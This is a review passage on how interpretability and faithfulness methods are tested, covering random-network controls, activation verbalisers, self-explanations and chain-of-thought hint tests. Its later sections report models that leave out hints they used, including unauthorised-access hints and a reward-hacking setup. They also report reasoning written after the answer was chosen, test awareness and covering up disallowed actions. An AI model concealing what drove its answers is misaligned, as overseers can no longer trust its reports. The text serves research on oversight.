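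The size of the edit also affects the result. The same model answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the false year was 2 to 5 years from the truth, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. The test therefore partly measures how implausible the planted fact is, and rejecting an absurd date is good judgement. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the planted value and the one from memory, and its answer included an objection that the source seemed wrong.

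Abbas and colleagues admit that a model might use a passage and still resist an edit to it. A model might also follow an edited passage without having needed the original. If it dates the first iPhone to 1967 because the passages do, that shows it will follow them against its memory, but its memory alone might have been enough when they gave the right year. If the passage and the memory would each have produced the answer without the other, removing only one of them doesn't change the answer, and the answer may not have a single source.

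## Explanations produced for untrained networks

Researchers can also test an explanation method by applying it to an untrained network, whose parameters are random numbers. If the method gives much the same explanation for this network as for the trained one, the explanation can't depend on what the trained model learned, however sensible it looks. This test doesn't require researchers to plant a rule or fact, or to decide which words ought to matter.

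### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues turned the idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). (A saliency map is a heat map, in this case of an image.) The first test replaces a model's parameters with random ones and compares the heat maps from before and after. Experimenters can randomise the whole network at once, work through it layer by layer, or randomise only one layer. The explanation should change. For example, if a model is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation.

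*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes the second test, which shuffles the labels of the training data and trains another model on them. This model can't learn any real connection between images and labels, so its heat maps should differ from the original model's. Two methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the parameters or the training data, although they had done well on other measures. Guided backpropagation works like an ordinary gradient method but discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the methods that leave the gradients unmodified did respond to randomisation. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the old and new heat maps fell almost to zero as soon as the last layer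 was randomised.

Passing these tests is little evidence that a method is faithful, since a method that computed its colours from the parameters by an arbitrary formula would pass too. Failing seems more serious, but the images may partly cause the failure. Suppose a picture shows a white digit on a black background, and black pixels have the value 0. Gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of 0 whatever the weights are, so even a random network's heat map has the shape of the digit.

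*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. Guided backpropagation had failed an earlier version of this test. That result still stands, because a map that stays the same under random weights is no evidence about the model, but it applies only to the kind of data on which the method failed. *Investigating sanity checks* reports that the outcome also depends on how the experimenters randomise the weights.

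### Features found in random transformers

More recent research applies the same control to sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that a person can name. At each word, a layer of the network produces a long list of numbers h, called an activation. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite it as

h ≈ b + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

where b is a constant, dⱼ is a fixed list of numbers that represents feature j, and zⱼ is how strongly that feature is active. "Sparse" means that nearly all the zⱼ are zero. A language model then looks at the texts on which a feature is active and writes a label for it, and an automatic score measures how well the label predicts where the feature is active.

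In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether automated interpretability scores are higher for trained models than for untrained ones. They took models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models, and trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each.

| Version | Parameters |
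|---|---|
| Trained | As released |
| Initial | The random values from before training |
| Randomised | New random values with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Randomised except embeddings | The same, but with the trained word embeddings |
| Control | As released, but with fresh noise in place of a word's embedding each time the word occurs |

Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as there are numbers in h (262,144 in the largest model), and at most 32 could be active at once. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters label them. They then gave the same Llama model texts with some words marked, and it judged from the label whether the marked words activate the feature.

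In the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained version, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Measures of how accurately the autoencoder reproduces h were also broadly similar for trained and random versions. Heap and colleagues repeated some cases with ten times as much text to train the autoencoders and got similar results.

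A good score is possible because a random network still passes information along. The word "keys" enters it as the same embedding every time, so it leaves a recognisable trace in later layers. An autoencoder can find that trace, and "active on the word keys" is then an accurate label. The control destroys this consistency, and its scores fell accordingly. Heap and colleagues give a mathematical reason for part of the effect. If the input to a layer is a mixture x = Dz + noise of a few active features z, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

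Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

which is again a mixture of the same features z. In their toy experiments, random networks with non-linear steps also seemed to make data sparser than it had been. They did not determine which effect matters more in the transformers.

The labels for a random network may therefore be perfectly true, but a high score is no evidence that the network has learned a concept. Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate the versions, the entropy of a feature's activity over different words:

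H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on word t. A feature active on one word has H = 0, and one spread evenly over eight words has H = 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there respond to topics rather than single words. In the random versions it tended to stay low. But high entropy is not good in itself, since it was also consistently high in the control, whose features had no useful labels.

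Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models. They compared average scores, whereas the 2018 tests compared the explanations themselves. Two sets of features can have the same average score but very different content. Heap and colleagues also tested only one family of models on one collection of text. Earlier studies of one-layer transformers and chess-playing models found clearly better results for trained networks than for random ones.

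### A dead salmon and a random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a statistical problem causes results like these. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

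The paper proposes to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, which researchers should report with its uncertainty and test against stated alternatives. Random networks are one such alternative. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B random ones, gives each result a score, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

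A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. The paper illustrates this with linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a network's activations to predict a property of the text. Researchers often take a successful probe as a sign that the network has computed the property.

Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing. However, no layer did significantly better than 100 random versions of BERT, although the gap widened in later layers. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random versions.

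The third experiment used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers improved it slightly, so the trained model finished clearly ahead. If the model had been compared only with guessing, all of this knowledge would have seemed to come from the layers, when most of it was already in the embeddings. Similarly, the layers that failed the part-of-speech test may well contain the information, but a random network would have preserved much of it too.

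*The Dead Salmons* points out that the test takes little compute, because 20 random networks can give a p as low as 1/21, or 0.048. That is low enough for a single test, but BERT has twelve layers, and the usual correction for twelve tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/12, or 0.0042. Reaching that takes at least 239 random networks, and even the 100 in the paper's experiments can't bring p below 0.0099. Anyone who tests every layer this way needs more random networks than the paper suggests. Skipping the correction instead would risk false positives, as in the salmon study.

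### Several explanations that fit equally well

An explanation can beat every random network and still be only one of several that fit the trained model. *The Dead Salmons* considers this a deeper problem than random error, and calls it non-identifiability. It treats an explanation e as a simplified model that should answer certain questions about the real one, such as what the output would be if some internal value were different. The error of the explanation is

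L(e) = average over the questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. If exactly one of the permitted explanations has the lowest error, the data can in principle single it out. If several share the lowest error, more data of the same kind won't help.

The paper gives an example small enough to check by hand. An input X is either 0 or 1. The network copies it to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. The candidate explanations are that the network uses A, that it uses B, and that it uses both. Setting B to 0 leaves the output unchanged, because A still carries the input, so "it uses A" fits perfectly. By the same reasoning, "it uses B" fits perfectly too, and "it uses both" also fits. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out "it uses both" but doesn't decide between the other two, because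 A and B are interchangeable.

Changing A and B separately distinguishes the explanations. If someone sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1. The explanation that mentions only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that mentions only A, which leaves the explanation that the network uses both. The same structure appears in the review that calls a film "mediocre, maybe even bad" and in an answer that a model could have taken from either a passage or its memory.

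Adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which questions will distinguish between them. The paper recommends reporting the whole set of explanations until someone finds those questions, rather than whichever one the method happens to return. Here, the report would be "either path is enough".

One objection is that a network carries out one particular computation, so there must be one true explanation. *The Dead Salmons* replies that a researcher who believes this still needs evidence that favours that explanation over the alternatives. Another objection is that better methods will solve the problem. The paper answers that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, were already statistical remedies. Both replies are fair, but the claim that most common explanation tasks have no unique answer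 is harder to assess, because an example with two nodes shows only that ties between explanations are possible. The framework also lets researchers choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, as long as they state the choice.

### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools describe a model's internal activity in sentences. A second language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation from the target model, usually in the place where a word would go, and describes what the activation contains or answers a question about it. These descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features. But the verbaliser could have recovered the input text from the activation and described that, or it could have filled in the answer from its own knowledge. In either case, the description may be correct but reveal nothing about the target model beyond what a reader could learn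 from the input.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests two such methods. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a verbaliser, a language model with no special training for this task. LIT trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations from the whole input. The test questions, also used in earlier studies, were about facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input. For comparison, Li and colleagues gave the same language model the input text and the question, but no activations.

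With a Llama model, LIT averaged 0.64, Patchscopes 0.38 and the text alone 0.64. With a Ministral model, the figures were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input from the Llama activations. Answering from these imperfect reconstructions averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. The scores on these questions therefore can't show that LIT does more than reconstruct the text, though they don't prove that it works this way.

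Li and colleagues ran a harder test using invented people with invented attributes, such as a country of origin and a favourite food. A model could know these facts only if it had been trained on them, so the team could choose which model had learned them. The table gives the accuracy with Llama models, averaged over six attributes.

| Models that had learned the facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
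| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target and verbaliser | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Verbaliser only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The last row corresponds to the untrained network. The target model had never learned the facts, yet the verbalisers performed as well as they did when it had learned them. A reader would have mistaken their answers for evidence of what the target had learned.

The last two rows come from a version with at most ten possible answers for each attribute, so guessing would be right at least a tenth of the time. Patchscopes is also marked correct if any of its many attempts contains the answer. The zeros in the first row may be partly due to the activations. In the version with fewer answers, a linear probe fitted to the target's activations averaged only 0.25, so the facts may have been hard to read from them by any method. But none of this explains why the target's knowledge made no difference.

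Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to train verbalisers on questions that are hard to answer from the text alone. They had another language model split the target model's written reasoning into a beginning and an end, then write a question about the end that would be hard to answer from the words of the beginning but might be answerable from the activations there. Replacing the older training questions with these raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. With further changes it reached 0.435.

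Bauer and colleagues also report a case in which activations seem to add information beyond the text. The task was to explain why a Qwen model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. An earlier verbaliser averaged 2.10 out of 5 when given activations from the last 50 tokens, which was higher than the Qwen model itself scored when given the full text. With only the last activation, the verbaliser scored 1.26. Even 2.10 is low, and Bauer and colleagues say that their improved verbalisers still frequently invent details.

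One remedy is to ask the verbaliser the same question several times and keep only answers that recur. In a task to find a secret word, the verbaliser was right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases in which at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised this to 94.3%, but left just 19.4% of the cases. Agreement also doesn't show that an answer came from the target model, because a verbaliser that had learned about the invented people in its own training might give the same answer ten times, whatever the target model had learned.

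Another precaution is to withhold the question from the verbaliser. The tool in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) receives only the activation and a fixed instruction, so it can't tailor a guess to the question. It could still use its own knowledge to fill gaps in the text it recovers from the activation.

### How developers check the descriptions

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, trains its verbalisers without question-and-answer pairs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models that they train together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation ĥ. The quality measure is

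FVE = 1 − average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and the bars stand for the size of the difference. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction. The systems in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Good reconstruction means that the text carries information about the activation, but not that its statements are true. The verbaliser and reconstructor might, for example, develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that reconstruction depends mostly on the text's ordinary meaning. Reconstruction could also be good if the verbaliser merely restated the input. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target model's earlier layers, so the verbatim input should produce something close to the original activation.

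As training progressed, the descriptions did better on five tests with known answers, such as identifying a user's occupation from hints in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five. They use the tests to compare verbalisers with each other, so the lack of a text-only comparison matters less.

False statements about the input were common, and training did not reduce them. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. General themes were right more often than details, and statements that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. These checks cover only statements about the input, because there is no text to check statements about the model's reasoning against.

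The developers test such statements by changing something and checking whether the effect fits the description. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The developers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's internal state. About half the time the model changed its rhyme, mostly to "mouse" or "house". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise that the added difference may simply have made mouse-related words more likely.

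Their second example avoids that problem. A prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Editing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and adding the resulting difference, produced more odd numbers than adding a random change of the same kind. This shows that the edited text had a meaningful effect on the model, but it is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, because a direction meaning "penalty" might have had the same effect whatever it had said.

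The developers ran similar checks on descriptions suggesting that Claude suspected a test without saying so. These descriptions were more common in test conversations than in ordinary use, and less common after the developers made the tests more realistic. In both comparisons the input text also changed, so a verbaliser that only described the text might have given the same results. Among 50 ordinary programming conversations, for example, the two with signs of suspicion were both about designing tests. In a third comparison, the developers altered the model's internal state directly, and the descriptions again changed as predicted. That objection is weaker here, because the prompt could stay the same.

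Descriptions can also suggest what to investigate, even if some details are wrong. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the answer began. The developers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Finding these examples was a proper reference check because the training data is independent of the verbaliser.

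Demand for such tools is growing because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks and towards safety work that could bring benefits within 6 to 18 months. The team made this change partly because it worries that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems in future, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations. The team also investigates unwanted behaviour by Claude, such as attempts to cover up disallowed actions, which often depends on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

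## The model's own account of its answer

Verbalisers need access to a model's activations, which most users don't have. But anyone can ask a model why it gave an answer, and current models usually reply with a clear and sensible explanation. Such an explanation can be correct about the subject but still misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

Addition gives a simple example. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated roughly how large the sum would be. Another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and together the paths produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is valid and gives the right result, so checking the arithmetic in the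 explanation would not have revealed the mismatch. (The trace is itself an approximation, because the researchers used a more readable substitute for parts of the network.)

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to describe its own computation. When it explains an answer afterwards, the model reads the question and its own answer and writes text that is likely to follow. It has learned from textbooks and human explanations how people explain a sum. Later training may reward explanations that human raters like, but the raters can't see inside the network. An accurate explanation is still possible, because the same parameters produce both the answer and the explanation. The second computation could in principle draw on the first, but tests are needed to show whether it does.

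### Asking for the important words

In one test, researchers ask the model to highlight the important words in its input instead of explaining its answer freely, so that they can compare its choices with those of attribution methods. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, did this with two datasets in which annotators had marked the important words. In the first, a model decides whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the second, it identifies a medical occupation from a short biography. In an example from the first dataset, "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" contradicts "There are ten children playing". The annotators marked "five" and "ten", while Llama 3 listed "children" and "playing".

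Despite such misses, the models' own lists usually matched the annotators' choices better than attribution scores did. On the biographies, Llama 3's best list scored 59 out of 100 on F1, compared with 39 for the best attribution method and 22 for random words. On the sentence pairs, the difference was often small, and for Llama 3 the best attribution method did as well as the best list.

For this comparison, Fayyaz and colleagues gave the models the correct label and asked which words supported it. A model can identify those words well without using them for its own answers. For example, before further training, Llama 2's accuracy on the sentence pairs was close to guessing, and masking every word of both sentences changed its answer in only 0.34% of cases. Its answers barely depended on the sentences, yet its best list of important words scored 51 for agreement with people, against 27 for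 random words.

A removal test on such a model reveals little about any highlight. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore trained the three open models on each task before measuring faithfulness. They masked the chosen words, up to the number that the annotators had marked, and counted how often the model's label changed. The table gives these percentages for the best of three attribution methods and the better of two prompts.

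| Words masked | Pairs: Mistral | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Biographies: Mistral | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attribution method | 52.7 | 61.0 | 56.0 | 20.4 | 19.5 | 15.2 |
| Model's own list | 40.3 | 55.0 | 50.7 | 19.5 | 17.7 | 16.1 |
| Annotators' words | 49.7 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 21.2 | 24.8 | 24.1 |
| Random words | 32.7 | 45.0 | 36.7 | 9.7 | 8.0 | 6.3 |

Attribution did better on the sentence pairs, but on the roughly one hundred biographies the differences are too small to mean much. Attention on Llama 3 did slightly worse there than random words. The limit also puts the models' lists at a disadvantage, because models sometimes named too few words, or words that were not in the text, which left less to mask. The annotators' results are more telling. Their words changed the label more often than the model's own list in all six columns, so people who knew nothing about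 the model identified the words it depended on better than the model did.

### Checking an explanation in a new conversation

A model's explanation often implies a prediction about the model's behaviour. If the explanation lists certain words as decisive, the model should be unable to answer when those words are removed. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) uses such predictions in a self-consistency check that requires only ordinary access to the model.

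In the paper's main example, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters reads a CV and answers that the candidate is not a good fit for a senior software job. The researchers then ask it for an edit of at most five words that would change the answer to yes. The model replaces a bachelor's degree in biology with one in computer science. In a new conversation, with no record of the first exchange, the model reads the edited CV and answers yes, so the explanation passes. The new conversation is essential, since otherwise the model might answer yes merely because the earlier request was still in its context.

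The other two checks concern words that the answer depends on. In one, the model lists the words needed to determine, say, the sentiment of a review, and the experimenters replace them with "[REDACTED]". In the other, the model makes the replacements itself. In both, the explanation passes if the model, given the redacted text in a new session, chooses "unknown" instead of a label.

Madsen and colleagues ran the checks on five models and four tasks, using only the cases that each model had first answered correctly. No kind of explanation was reliable across all the models and tasks. For film reviews, edits worked best with Llama 2, lists of words with Mistral, and redaction with the larger Falcon model. The large Llama 2's edits passed consistently only on film reviews, and its lists only on two other tasks. Changing the wording of the request made little difference, so poor wording probably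 doesn't explain the failures.

Passing this check is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. A degree in computer science might have changed the answer to yes whatever the reason for the original no. Madsen and colleagues also point out that a model that imitates people well in both its classifications and its explanations would pass without any insight into itself. A failure is evidence against the explanation tested, but it doesn't show that the model could never give a better one.

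Agreement between two explanations is even weaker evidence of faithfulness. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked models whether two records described the same thing, then asked for importance scores and an edit that would reverse the answer. With Claude 4.6, the edits agreed relatively well with the scores under various prompts. But the same model produced both and could have made them fit each other. The experimenters also asked the models for the exact procedure behind their scores. The addition example shows why answers to that question need a separate check.

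### Hints in the question

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) pointed out that a chain of thought doesn't necessarily cause the answer that follows it. Being written first therefore doesn't guarantee that it is more trustworthy than an explanation written after the answer. To test whether the chain affects the answer, the paper cut chains off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after the first sentence as with the full chain, the remaining sentences probably did not decide it. They could still describe the model's reasons correctly, so this result doesn't prove that the chain is unfaithful.

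The hint test gets closer to what the model used. Experimenters ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "a Stanford professor indicates the answer is [A]". If the model changes its answer to A, the hint very likely caused the change, and the experimenters check whether the chain of thought mentions it:

mention rate = (changed answers whose chain mentions the hint) / (all answers changed to the hinted option)

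In April 2025, Anthropic reported results for two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Averaged over all types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. One type of hint gave the answer along with a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, and left the model to decide whether to use the answer. Claude mentioned these hints 41% of the time and R1 19% of the time. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

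Anthropic also trained a version of Claude on harder mathematics and programming problems, expecting it to rely more on its written reasoning and so to report more of it. At first the model mentioned the hints more often, by 63% in relative terms on one set of questions and 41% on another, but the rate then levelled off at 28% and 20%. In another experiment, training rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to choose them in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. For example, a model asked which of four things increases the risk of cancer, with a hint pointing to fish, might argue at length for fish without mentioning the hint.

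Other experiments with R1 show how much the rate at which it mentions a hint depends on the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports a rate of 59% for R1, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which R1 mentioned nearly all the harmful hints and hardly any of the helpful ones.

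| Hints given to R1 | Share mentioned |
|---|---|
| Cues in general-knowledge questions (Chua and Evans) | 59% |
| All types (Anthropic) | 39% |
| Unauthorised access and similar (Anthropic) | 19% |
| Harmful hints in logic puzzles | 94.6% |
| Helpful hints in logic puzzles | under 2% |

No single number in this table can be taken as R1's faithfulness. The results do support Chua and Evans's finding that reasoning models reported the cues far more often than the other models on the same test. Anthropic adds that its questions were easy enough to answer without a written chain of thought, and that a harder task might force a model to write down what it is using. Anthropic's documentation has stated that the test no longer works on some later Claude models because they no longer follow the hints, but outside experimenters have disputed this. Ignoring the hints is a good sign for a model's answers,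 but it leaves no cases in which to measure the mention rate, so it isn't evidence that the model's explanations are faithful.

### The same question in reverse

Hints are artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", each in a separate conversation. The right answers are opposite, so a model that answers no to both has got one wrong, and its two chains of thought show how it justified each answer.

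Gemini 2.5 Flash applied different standards to two versions of a question about the Ajay River in India and a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it reasoned that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense, and again answered no. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 99% of the time to the first and 63% of the time to the second. Either chain of reasoning might look reasonable on its own, but the change of standard suggests that something other than the stated argument was deciding the answer.

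Arcuschin and colleagues set three conditions for calling a pair unfaithful, to avoid counting ordinary mistakes. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Across all questions of the same type, its answers had to lean at least 5 percentage points towards yes or no. It also had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against this lean. They tested 15 models, plus one without instruction training, on 4,834 pairs, with ten attempts at each question.

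| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 0.04% |

The last figure amounts to two pairs of questions. It is compatible with the 25% mention rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the two percentages have different denominators. The hint test counts only answers that a hint has changed, while this test counts all pairs, including the many in which nothing would lead a model to answer wrongly. If a model chose its answers first and justified them afterwards, this test would not detect it as long as both answers were correct.

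The 0.04% rate was also low partly because Claude was cautious. With a limit of 1,024 thinking tokens, it failed to give a clear yes or no at least once on 27.1% of the questions. With a limit of 64,000, this fell to 6.5%, and the share of unfaithful pairs rose slightly. At the higher limit, Claude invented reasons for its answers to some questions that it had declined at the lower limit for lack of information.

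Arcuschin and colleagues considered whether the models had simply recalled different facts when the wording changed. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the argument stayed the same but the facts differed between the chains, for instance with two release dates for the same film. But in a median of 18% of the pairs, the model switched arguments without such a change in the facts, which differences in recall can't explain. The researchers could also partly predict the model's lean towards yes or no from its activations before the reasoning began. This supports the view that the model sometimes reaches its conclusion before writing out its reasoning, although they did not trace how the conclusion shapes the text.

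Some of the pairs may also be less contradictory than they seem, because their questions are ambiguous. Rates in earlier versions were between 3.2 and 19.6%, and removing ambiguous questions reduced them to the present figures. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the remaining questions are ambiguous, which is more than the whole rate for several models. Ambiguity can't account for the 13.49%, but it makes the ranking of the best models uncertain.

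Researchers found another kind of mismatch in models' answers to problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics exam for university students. One problem asked for which exponents n an equation had whole-number solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, tried one example for n = 2, found that it failed, and wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The final answer was right, but the chain of thought contained no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model classed the step as invalid. Reasoning models took fewer such shortcuts than non-reasoning models from the same developers.

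### What an omission proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses leaving something out with describing it wrongly. A network combines many influences, and a few sentences can't list them all. A chain of thought that omits the professor's hint may still correctly describe other things the model used.

They first repeated the usual result. On three small models, the chain left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. They then replaced each of those chains with three dots and asked the model for its answer again. If the answer changed, the chain had been contributing to the original one. Depending on the model and hint, the answer changed for up to 60% of the chains classified as unfaithful by the hint test. They also trained the model to forget what one step of the chain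 expresses and checked whether its answer changed. For one of the Llama models, at least half of the chains this test could assess contained a step that affected the answer.

Their other argument uses repeated attempts. If a model leaves out the hint only because its account is selective, then it should mention the hint sooner or later. They generated 128 chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k would mention it:

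faithful@k = average of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

where n is the number of chains that led to the hinted answer, c is how many of them mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. With the professor's hint, a small Gemma model came close to 0.9 at k = 16. The other two models stayed below 0.5, and with hints hidden in metadata or in marks beside the answers, more attempts hardly helped.

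This is weaker support than Zaman and Srivastava suggest. The measure cannot fall as k grows, whatever the reason for the omissions. If every chain had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the measure would reach about 0.9 at 16 attempts. A user normally sees one chain, so the 13% is the relevant figure for that user. The language model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. With 16 attempts, it has 16 chances to report a false mention, although the flat curves for the other hints suggest that this doesn't explain the whole rise.

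The best evidence for their view comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, x the question, h the hint, c the chain written without the hint, and c_h the chain written with it. Then

direct effect = p(x with h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither the hint nor the new chain. If adding only the hint raises it to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If adding only the new chain raises it to 0.40, the indirect effect is 0.30. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three tasks, even though the chains did not mention the hint. The text of such chains therefore moves the model towards the hinted answer.

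But a chain of thought can influence the model's answer without showing why the model wrote it that way. A made-up argument that fish causes cancer would also make the model more likely to answer "fish". The hint would then have its effect partly through the chain, but the chain would still mislead a reader who wanted to know why the model chose fish. Leaving out the hint doesn't make every sentence of the reasoning false, and incomplete reasoning can still be informative. Whatever one calls it, the omission still matters to anyone who needs to know whether a model relied on a leaked answer. Both sides of the argument can accept the practical conclusion of Arcuschin and colleagues that a chain of thought is more useful for spotting bad reasoning than for certifying that an answer is sound.

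### Testing the tests

The reply depends on whether other tests of faithfulness work. Earlier that year, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) had examined several of them. It creates pairs of explanations in which one should be faithful and the other not, and checks which one each test rates as more faithful.

The method, called Causal Diagnosticity, changes what a model believes to be true. Take the question "Is Paris the capital of France?" One edited copy of a model holds that the capital is Berlin, and another that it is London. Both should answer no, but for different reasons. "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second. For a test F, the score is

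D(F) = share of pairs in which F(faithful explanation) > F(unfaithful explanation)

and choosing at random gives 0.5. The table shows two of the four tasks for five tests of chains of thought. The first four measure how the model's confidence changes after someone cuts the chain short, replaces it with dots, inserts a mistake, or rewords it. CC-SHAP compares Shapley-based scores to see whether the same input words influenced the explanation and the answer.

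| Test | Fact checking: Qwen | Gemma | Multi-step reasoning: Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Replacing with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Inserting a mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Rewording | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

No test was significantly better than chance on every model and task. Replacing the chain with dots picked the faithful explanation 82% of the time on one model and 28% on the other. Rewording was the most consistent test. It scored above 0.5 in all eight combinations of model and task, but was significantly better than chance in only five.

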